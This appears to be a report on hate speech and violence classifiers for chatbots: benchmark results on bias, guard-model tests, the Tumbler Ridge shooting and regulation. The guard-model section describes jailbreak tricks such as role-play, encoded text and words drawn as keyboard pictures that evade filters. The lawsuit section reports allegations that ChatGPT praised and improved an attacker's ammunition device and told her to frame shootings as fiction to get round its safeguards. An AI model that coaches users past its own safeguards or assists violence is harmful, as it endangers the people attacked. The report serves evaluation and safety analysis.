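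Software engineers call this approach functional testing. In *HateCheck* (2020), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues applied it to hate speech with 3,728 short English texts, sorted into 18 tests for kinds of hate and 11 for harmless text that resembles hate. They chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people who work on online hate at British, German and American organisations. They wrote each harmless text by changing a hateful one as little as possible.

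The table shows the percentage of texts that two commercial services, Perspective API and SiftNinja, classified correctly in the winter of 2020–21.

| Kind of text | Right answer | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred of a group | Hateful | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Implied contempt for a group | Hateful | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Attack using a slur | Hateful | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Neutral mention of a group | Harmless | 84.1 | 100.0 |
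| Praise for a group | Harmless | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Hostile statement with a "no" or "not" that reverses it | Harmless | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Criticism that quotes hate speech | Harmless | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Reclaimed slur | Harmless | 28.4 | 18.5 |

Perspective caught almost all open hatred but also wrongly flagged almost every sentence of the form "No Muslim deserves to die". SiftNinja flagged much less harmless text, but only because it flagged little text of any kind, including just 9% of the hateful texts.

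Newer models have mostly learned these distinctions. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.976 on HateCheck when Paschalides and colleagues gave it a definition that explicitly exempted reclaimed slurs and criticism of hate, though they could not rule out that the models had seen the test during training. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a functional test shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness. Of the real posts in the HateXplain dataset that annotators considered offensive but not hateful, Sol still labelled 42% as hate speech.

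### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur against that group by using it as a sign of pride or friendship. Chance and Chang audited how classifiers handle this, using 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs, which target Black people, gay people and women. Members of the targeted groups had labelled each use as reclaimed or derogatory.

The audit tested four moderation models (OpenAI's moderation model, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat), with Perspective as an older baseline. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so labeling every post "reclaimed" would be about 59% accurate. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model exceeded that accuracy, and only after the researchers supplied definitions.

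Chance and Chang also measured agreement with the community's majority label using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did best on the sexist slur and worst on the anti-Black one, where nearly every score was below zero. Moderation models were not consistently better or worse than general-purpose ones. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, but its developers designed it for chatbot requests, not social media.

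Part of the disagreement may come from the test itself. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt left this out. Filters in ordinary use often lack this information too, so the test is realistic, but a wrong answer may reflect missing context more than poor judgement. Nearly half of the posts came from a collection that people wrote to challenge classifiers, and several of the models are now old.

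Chance and Chang tried to stop ShieldGemma from wrongly flagging reclaimed language by adding a sentence to its policy saying that such language is not a violation. The model's F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but its average violation score fell by 0.06 for derogatory posts as well as by 0.13 for reclaimed ones. For posts with the anti-Black slur, the scores fell almost equally, by 0.13 for derogatory posts and 0.15 for reclaimed ones. The added sentence worked much like a higher threshold, making the model flag fewer posts of both kinds.

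### Dialect and the names of groups

Classifiers can be biased against African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which showed that models trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as other tweets. Much of the bias began with the human labels. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

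In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found the same bias in all five.

Later tests suggest that the bias persists. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used model, gave text in African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average as text in standard American English. For "identity hate" the ratio was 8.8. A large ratio may not mean that more text is flagged, because a score that rises from 0.01 to 0.088 is still far below most thresholds. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a related bias in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. These models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American text, and often scored the mainstream version higher. Such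 a bias could affect how the chatbot writes, even if the operator uses no filter.

Developers can reduce the bias by training a classifier to detect toxicity while discouraging it from relying on signs of dialect. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) reports that this substantially reduced false positives on African American English with little loss of overall performance. Raising the threshold for flagging text in the dialect would be a worse remedy because, as Sabadin and colleagues point out, it would also leave the dialect's speakers less protected from abuse.

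The name of a group can also mislead a classifier. If most of the training examples that contain "gay" are insults, the classifier may treat the word itself as a sign of hate. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent over five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's Jigsaw unit. The services often relied on terms such as "black" to predict hate speech, and they flagged too much harmless content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people. OpenAI and Amazon did slightly better than the others.

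Choosing the threshold that works best on average can make this much worse for texts about one group. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) set each detector's threshold to get the best F1 across a whole collection of texts. All but one of the detectors then did badly on texts about gay people, flagging statements such as "Gay people are awesome". They report that Perspective made 508 wrongful flags and only 87 correct ones, though the exact counts are doubtful because their newly generated collection had at most 486 texts about each group. The problem disappeared when they went back to the results of an earlier study, and they concluded that their own thresholds had caused it.

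### Counter-speech and news reports

People who object to hate speech often repeat it, and classifiers can wrongly flag their posts as hateful. One campaigner complained to Röttger and colleagues that posts quoting someone to criticise them "will get picked up by the system". In the HateCheck tests, Perspective correctly classified only about 17% of the 314 texts that criticised hate. In 2025 Hartmann and colleagues still found that all five commercial services flagged too much counter-speech.

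The best current models are much better at classifying counter-speech, at least in short sentences. GPT-6 Sol's score on HateCheck implies fewer than 80 mistakes in total. Even if all of them were on counter-speech, the model would have classified about three-quarters of those texts correctly.

News articles about extremism pose the same difficulty over a longer text, since they may quote a manifesto for several paragraphs without explicitly condemning it. No one seems to have tested specifically how often classifiers flag such articles, but in the study of extremist text in training data, 4 of the 30 flagged documents that Mattheis read were news reports.

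Zhang and colleagues provide indirect evidence from online comments. Their rule on offensive wording exempted mild, joking or quoted words unless they were severe or dominated the text. GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the comments that broke this rule but classified only 63% of all the comments correctly, so it must have flagged many that the rule allowed. A news organisation that used such a model to screen readers' comments or its own archive would need to check quotations separately.

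### How an average hides one group's errors

A hypothetical service has 10,000 harmless messages, 9,500 in standard English and 500 in a minority dialect. Its classifier wrongly flags 1% of the standard English messages and 20% of the dialect messages.

| Invented example | Harmless messages | Wrongly flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 9,500 | 95 | 1% |
| Minority dialect | 500 | 100 | 20% |
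| All messages | 10,000 | 195 | 1.95% |

A company could truthfully report that its classifier handles 98% of harmless messages correctly even if those written in one dialect were 20 times as likely as the rest to be wrongly flagged. If only 5% of harmless messages were in that dialect, they would barely lower the average, yet they would account for more than half of the wrongful flags.

For HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues trained the language model BERT on a collection of tweets, then tested it on sentences that were identical except for the group they named. It classified between 69% and 74% of the sentences correctly for each of six groups, including Muslims and disabled people, but only 35% for women. The average across the seven groups, 66%, doesn't show that gap. When they trained the same model on different tweets, it did worst on sentences about disabled people (37%), so the gaps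 depended on the training data.

### Implied and coded hate

A classifier that relies on offensive words will miss hate speech that contains none. Hartmann and colleagues found that all five commercial services missed too much implicit hate speech, especially against LGBTQ people. One of their examples ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. The sentence contains no slur and does not name a race, so a classifier has to associate melanin with skin color to detect the racism.

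Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in newer general-purpose models. GPT-5.2 caught nearly all of the online comments with offensive wording but only 33% of those that broke the rule on harmful intent. Perspective scored higher on implied contempt in HateCheck, at 85%, but those sentences still named the group, as in the claim that its members "belong in a zoo".

Coded terms are harder still, because a classifier can recognise one only if it has learned the code. Even with ordinary slurs, which appear in dictionaries, Perspective caught only 66% of attacks, compared with 98.6% of open attacks that named a group. If members of a movement began calling refugees "the tourists", a classifier trained the year before would have learned the word only from talk about holidays. It could learn the new meaning from fresh examples, but users might have moved on to another word by then. HateCheck's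 sentences are fixed, so it does not test how classifiers handle changes in language.

Narrow training data make both problems worse. Hartmann and colleagues cite an analysis which found that, among the tweets Waseem and Hovy labelled, a single author wrote 70% of the sexist ones and a single author wrote 90% of the racist ones. A classifier trained on those tweets may learn one person's writing style and miss the same opinion expressed in another.

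### Languages with little training data

Developers have millions of labelled examples in English but few in many other languages, so they often machine-translate the English ones. Insults do not always translate well. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extended HateCheck to ten more languages, left out the tests on reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

Sabadin and colleagues tested five freely available systems, ranging from a word list to two current guard models, in eleven languages. They measured how well each system ranked hateful sentences above similar but harmless ones, and compared the result with the accuracy of individual native speakers. The systems did worse than the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language.

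More capable systems did better in nine of the languages, but even they stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. This widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served users. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a vendor in this field, and so may have an interest in finding fault with existing systems, but the study used public tests and did not evaluate a Tuteliq product.

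A classifier that serves a language's speakers poorly can also appear fair to them. If it understands almost nothing in their language, it may flag almost nothing, and its false positive rate will be close to zero. A company that published only that rate would appear to treat those speakers best, even though it was leaving them unprotected. SiftNinja's results on HateCheck show the same pattern in English.

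The consequences can be severe. Sabadin and colleagues cite an independent assessment, commissioned by Facebook, which concluded that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. They also cite Amnesty International's finding that Meta's moderation failed to respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. Staffing and company priorities also matter in such cases, so neither one shows how much harm better classifiers would have prevented.

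### Hate written by language models

Developers trained most older detectors on text written by people, so the detectors may not work on text from a language model. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 7,838 hand-labelled texts that six language models wrote about 34 identity groups. One of the detectors, Perspective, had an F1 score of 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 but only 0.621 on text from the newer GPT-4.

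Much of this drop came from harmless texts being wrongly flagged. GPT-4 often swore for emphasis, even when praising a group, and 53% of its harmless texts contained profanity, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5. Perspective's accuracy on harmless texts fell from about 82% to 46%. Shen and colleagues also found that GPT-4's texts were less readable and more varied in vocabulary, which may have further reduced the detectors' accuracy.

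When Becker and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026, OpenAI's newer moderation model still did worse on the GPT-4 texts (F1 0.658) than on the original GPT-3.5 texts (0.941). It missed about 15% of the hateful texts across all six models. But its F1 was only 0.520 on comments by people, so text from language models is not generally harder to classify.

Becker and colleagues also collected new texts with the same prompts, including two that try to bypass a model's safety training. This time GPT-4 and two newer OpenAI models wrote nothing hateful, while a small Mistral model wrote hateful text in 1,253 of 1,836 responses. The researchers say that detectors still do worse on text from newer models such as GPT-5. But the GPT-5 model they used wrote nothing hateful, so a poor result on its text could reflect only false alarms. Most of the new labels also came from another language model,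 which agreed with human labels about 88% of the time. Little is therefore known about how well detectors catch hateful text from the strongest current models.

### Whose judgement a label should reflect

Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. The choice of annotators can therefore change whom a classifier protects and whom it flags.

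Companies usually label each text by majority vote among whichever annotators are available. This is cheap and gives every user the same rule, based on how a typical reader would take the text, but it puts small groups at a disadvantage. If a group makes up 10% of a large pool of annotators and the company draws three at random for each text, all three will be from outside the group about 73% of the time (0.9³), and members of the group will hold a majority less than 3% of the time. If they understand a word differently from everyone else, the labels will almost never reflect it.

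The alternative is to ask members of the group a text is about to label it. They are more likely to recognise a reclaimed slur or a coded insult, and they bear the harm if the classifier misses an attack. But a company must find enough annotators, decide who counts as a member of the group, and ask those people to read abuse aimed at them.

Members of a group also disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) collected the labels that Chance and Chang later used. Its 21 annotators were recruited through professional networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.21 for the sexist slur, 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.06 for the anti-Black one. When asked whether they would report a post, annotators agreed only slightly more if they assumed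 its author was a member of the group (0.18) than if they assumed the author was an outsider (0.15).

Chance and colleagues did not train the annotators, which may have lowered agreement, and 21 AI researchers cannot represent three large communities. But these annotators had similar professional backgrounds and still disagreed, so a wider sample would probably not agree much more. Like any majority vote, a vote among them discards the judgments of whichever group is smaller, the members who find the word hurtful or those who use it with friends.

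For blatant hate, the choice of annotators matters little. At least four of five annotators agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of HateCheck's original sentences, because Röttger and colleagues had left out contested subjects such as humour. For reclaimed slurs and dialect, the judgement of the group that uses them deserves more weight than a general vote, since outsiders often lack the knowledge to tell friendly use from abuse. A company could also record what share of each group would flag a text, instead of keeping only the majority label. This would show which decisions were contested, but the company would still have to choose how many objections are enough to block a message.

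## How filters, human review and police referral fit together

Every classifier makes mistakes, so companies use several safeguards for a chatbot. Some act on a single message within a second, while others take days and consider everything a user has written.

### What each layer has to go on

The table lists the possible layers in the order they act. Not every product has all of them.

| Layer | What it has to go on | What it lacks |
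|---|---|---|
| Check on the user's message | One message, perhaps with a few earlier ones | The reply, and the user's purpose |
| The model's own refusal | The conversation so far | Other conversations, unless the product has a memory |
| Check on the reply | The reply, and usually the message | What the user will do with the answer |
| Review of whole conversations | Patterns across many messages or a whole account | Other accounts, other chatbots and life offline |
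| Human review | Whatever the software selected | Everything the software passed over |
| Account action | The details the user registered with | The same person's next account |
| Referral to police | The company's report and the police's own records | Anything the company did not send |

Suppose a user asks on Monday when a school has its lunch break, on Wednesday which rifles an 18-year-old can buy, and on Friday for a story about a bullied student's revenge. A check on single messages would probably pass all three. The earlier questions might make the model less likely to write the story if they were in the same conversation, but not if the user had started a new one each day. A review of the whole account could connect the three requests, and a human reviewer would then have to decide whether the user was writing fiction or planning an attack.

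Checking the reply can catch a disguised request, because the answer usually has to be in plain language to be useful. But many chatbots display a reply as they write it, so the operator must either hold the text back until the check finishes or risk withdrawing a sentence that the user has already read.

Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer faces none of these layers except the model's refusals.

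### BELLS-O: detection, false alarms, delay and cost

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems that check messages or replies. Some were specialised guard models, and others were general-purpose language models asked to judge whether a text was harmful. The message test used 1,100 clearly harmful requests in 11 categories and 300 clearly harmless ones. For the reply test, an uncensored model wrote the answers. The table shows some of the systems with the highest recall.

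| System | Text checked | Recall | False positive rate | Delay (seconds) | Cost per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (specialised) | Messages | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.129 |
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | Messages | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.064 |
| Ministral 3B (general) | Messages | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $0.029 |
| Qwen3Guard (specialised) | Replies | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $0.086 |
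| GPT-5.2 (general) | Replies | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $0.950 |
| Ministral 3B (general) | Replies | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | $0.014 |

The differences in recall between the specialised and general systems in the table are not statistically significant, so an operator would choose on the other three measures. Checking a million replies with GPT-5.2 would cost $950 and add more than a second to each. Qwen3Guard would cost $86, or about $11 if the operator processed replies in batches. Ministral is the cheapest, but it would wrongly block more than one in every 20 harmless replies.

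A system that flags none of 300 harmless texts has a measured false positive rate of 0.0%, but its true rate could still be about 1%. The earlier calculation of precision showed that, at that rate, most flags would be wrong on a service where one message in a thousand is harmful. Real traffic also includes the borderline messages that Waibl and colleagues left out.

Checking both the user's message and the model's reply catches more harmful exchanges than checking only one, but it also blocks more harmless ones, because either check can raise a false alarm. Qwen3Guard missed 5.1% of harmful messages and 4.2% of harmful replies. If those misses were independent, only about 2 in 1,000 harmful exchanges would pass both checks. The real share is probably higher, because a request vague enough to pass the first check may well produce a reply that also looks harmless.

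Results were much worse for jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues applied the same tricks, such as role-play and encoded text, to harmful and harmless requests. The median specialised detector wrongly flagged 50.4% of the harmless ones, compared with 14.2% for general models. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 95.3% of the attacks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests, so it was mostly detecting the trick rather than the intent. Newer and larger general models tended to raise fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. When the researchers drew words as pictures made of keyboard characters, the median system caught only 11.6% of attacks. Checking the chatbot's reply might still catch these attacks, because the reply would probably be in ordinary words.

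BELLS-O tests filters for hateful content only on users' messages, not on models' replies. Waibl and colleagues left hate speech out of the replies because most of their hateful prompts were statements, and models tended to agree with them without adding new harmful information. That choice is sensible for a test of dangerous instructions, but when a user says that all migrants are criminals, agreement is itself the harm. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found uncritical validation in about a fifth of mainstream chatbots' responses. The benchmark also leaves out long conversations, and it excludes the classifiers that Anthropic builds around its own models because other companies cannot buy them separately.

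### What happened before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

There is little public data on how well human review, bans and police referral work, so much of the debate relies on one case. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

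OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. The company's vice president of global policy described the events in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26 (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. They found a violation, and the company banned the account.

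OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio that it had flagged the account for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities". According to The Decoder, the user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed alerting Canadian police before management decided against it.

OpenAI's policy at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary writes that the company did not identify "credible and imminent planning" in what it could see. She adds that it has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack even when the danger is real.

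OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return failed to detect Van Rootselaar's second account. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI had contacted it after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

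So the classifier worked, and people read what it had flagged. The ban failed because she evaded it, and the decision not to tell the police was arguably a failure too. Better detection of violent text would not have prevented either failure.

### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary says that mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases, and that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered it today. She promised that the company would give Canadian police a direct contact, get better at detecting banned users who return, regularly reassess the thresholds in its automated systems, and refer users to local helplines. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

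In her letter, she dates the work on new criteria to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have begun relaxing its rule before the attack. She doesn't mention re-examining accounts the company had banned under the old rule. When a company lowers its threshold, it makes sense to review recent cases that narrowly missed the old one.

### What the lawsuits allege

Survivors, victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in California. Thirty new plaintiffs brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The province alleges that OpenAI's safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. The allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over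 Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, the family of a badly wounded child alleges that ChatGPT gave the attacker "information, guidance, and assistance" and acted as her counsellor, confidant and ally. The magazine Mother Jones, quoting unnamed sources, reported that the chatbot called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and advised her on improving it. The magazine also reported that ChatGPT had told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting shootings as fiction. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable.

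OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases on December 7 and accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused her prompts more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. Both sides could be right about the conversations, because a chatbot that refused 99% of one person's dangerous requests would give about 18 answers for every 1,800 refusals.

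Even if each refusal was correct, hundreds of refusals to one user are a warning sign that no single message contains. OpenAI could count refusals per account and send users with high counts to a human reviewer, though this would also flag people who enjoy provoking chatbots.

More evidence is coming, because on December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chat logs entirely secret and ordered their release on December 8. She made an exception for conversations involving "tactical advice and operational guidance" on explosives or other weapons. British Columbia had also been asking for the logs. Niki Sharma, its attorney general at the time, said OpenAI had refused to share them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

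### When to tell the police

One argument for earlier referral is that the police may have information a company cannot get. OpenAI had only the user's words, while the police may know whether she owns a gun, whether officers have visited the house before and whether a school has reported her. They can also talk to her without arresting her.

Requiring imminent danger before a police referral also works poorly with banning the user, because once the company closes the account, it can no longer observe whether a vague plan is becoming definite. If a threat is credible but not imminent in June, the company bans the user without telling the police, and then can't see whether the threat has become imminent by February. The company could instead keep the account open under close review, or treat the ban as a reason to consider a referral.

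But very few people who write about violence commit it. Wolfowicz and colleagues noted that fewer than 1% of people with radical views ever act on them violently, and the share is presumably even smaller among all people who write angry messages or crime stories. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts in a year, 5 of which belong to future attackers. If they refer 4 of those 5 and 3% of the rest, the police will receive about 300 reports about harmless people and 4 about dangerous ones. These figures are invented, and real ones would be useful, but any plausible set gives a similar imbalance.

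A wrong referral can do serious harm. OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that referring users too often could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson is a law firm campaigning on the case, so it has no reason to help OpenAI by repeating this argument. Mistakes might also affect some groups more than others. If a classifier wrongly flags one dialect more often than another, the first dialect's speakers will face human review more often, and police will visit some of them.

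Privacy also matters to people who are never referred to the police. Someone troubled by violent thoughts may confide in a chatbot because nobody else is listening. If such users learn that a confession can lead to a police visit, some will stop confiding, and the chatbot will have no chance to talk them out of violence.

On balance, it seems better to drop the strict imminence requirement but still require something more concrete than violent language, such as buying a weapon, naming a victim or studying a particular building. A gory short story would not be enough. Whether Van Rootselaar's first account would have met that standard is unclear, because the public doesn't yet know exactly what it contained. No one can say whether a police visit in the summer of 2025 would have prevented the shooting.

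OpenAI's new rule is more flexible, but O'Leary gives no figures for how many more people OpenAI has referred under it or how many of them proved dangerous. Without those figures, outsiders can judge the rule only by the attacks it fails to prevent. O'Leary promised to work on transparency about referrals.

### Refusing, challenging, calming and directing to help

Most decisions happen long before a police referral, when the chatbot has to reply to someone who sounds dangerous. Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate argues that the requests in *Killer Apps* called for "an immediate and total refusal". A chatbot is plainly right to refuse to tell a user which rifle would kill the most people, but that doesn't mean its reply should end there.

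A bare refusal gives the user nothing else to respond to, so the obvious next step is to reword the request or try another chatbot. A reply can withhold the information and still challenge a false belief, such as the idea that a local synagogue is behind the user's eviction. It can also try to calm the user by asking what happened today and whether anyone is with them, or direct them to a crisis line, a doctor or a group that helps people leave extremist movements.

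The methods suit different users. Facts may help someone who is unsure about a conspiracy theory, as in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, but they will do little for an enraged person who holds no such theory. Trying to calm a user risks sycophancy, because "I understand why you're angry with them" can sound like agreement that the anger is justified. Helpline referrals are the safest response to write, but they are also the easiest for users to ignore.

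There is little evidence that any of these prevents violence. After the killing of Charlie Kirk, a conversation with a chatbot weakened people's conspiracy beliefs but did not measurably change their support for violence. Jaswant Singh Chail surrendered at Windsor Castle after remembering that his chatbot had told him his purpose was to live. By OpenAI's count, Van Rootselaar received more than 500 suggestions to seek professional help but still carried out her attack. Researchers cannot tell from single cases which kind of reply works best, and a trial would need an enormous number of participants because attacks are so rare. They could more easily measure whether users contact a helpline or return to the violent subject the next day.

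Users may also dislike the softer replies. OpenAI says that Van Rootselaar complained about the chatbot's updates after a series of "safe completions", its term for answers that give only the help that is safe. If a user moves to a less careful product, the original chatbot can no longer try to persuade them.

These layers can interfere with each other. If a filter blocks a threatening message before it reaches the model, the person who wrote it gets a fixed notice instead of a reply from the model. When a message expresses violent intent but asks for nothing dangerous, an operator may do better to let the model answer, instruct it to calm the user, and flag the conversation for review.

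### Providers' legal duties in December 2026

**European Union.** The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on very large platforms and search engines. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks of ChatGPT's search function, pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish reports (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The company has until January 2027 to comply (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*). The DSA's general rules for search engines already apply.

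The designation is based on ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU. It is less clear how far the new duties apply to conversations in which the chatbot doesn't search, and Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the Commission to answer many such questions only as it supervises the service.

Article 18 of the DSA requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to inform the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is debatable whether a chatbot that stores conversations is a hosting service as well as a search engine. If it is, a company in OpenAI's position would have to report suspected crimes of this kind even if the danger was not imminent.

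The EU's AI Act instead regulates models according to their risks. Its code of practice for general-purpose models names four systemic risks, and hate speech is not among them. Waibl and colleagues list the four as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

**United Kingdom.** Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, explains in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) that the Act does not cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. A chatbot that searches the web is therefore covered, but a companion app that only chats with its user may not be. Chatbot text that someone shares on a social network counts as ordinary user content.

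Services covered by the Online Safety Act must reduce the risk of illegal activity and act proactively against "priority offences". These include terrorism and racially or religiously aggravated public order offences (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*). Much hateful and extremist text is lawful, so these duties do not cover it for adult users.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on April 29, lets ministers close this gap by extending the rules to AI services, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026). They have not yet done so, but on December 8 the government opened a consultation on how to use the power. The consultation runs until January 26, 2027, with regulations to follow later that year. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) illustrates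 the gap with Ofcom's investigation into X over sexualised images that Grok had created. Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. Once the rules cover such services, Ofcom will be able to fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

**United States and Canada.** The Tumbler Ridge cases may decide whether an American AI company has a duty to warn anyone. OpenAI argues that it doesn't have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. The comparison partly favours OpenAI, because a therapist knows the patient and is trained to assess threats. But OpenAI had staff whose job was to assess whether users were dangerous, and the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT took on the role of a counsellor.

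Corley has already rejected one of OpenAI's privacy arguments, though only in deciding whether to seal the logs. OpenAI cited the Stored Communications Act, a US federal law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications, and she found that the company had not shown the law applies to ChatGPT. In Canada, the changes O'Leary described to the minister are the company's own commitments. British Columbia is asking the California court to make changes of this kind compulsory.
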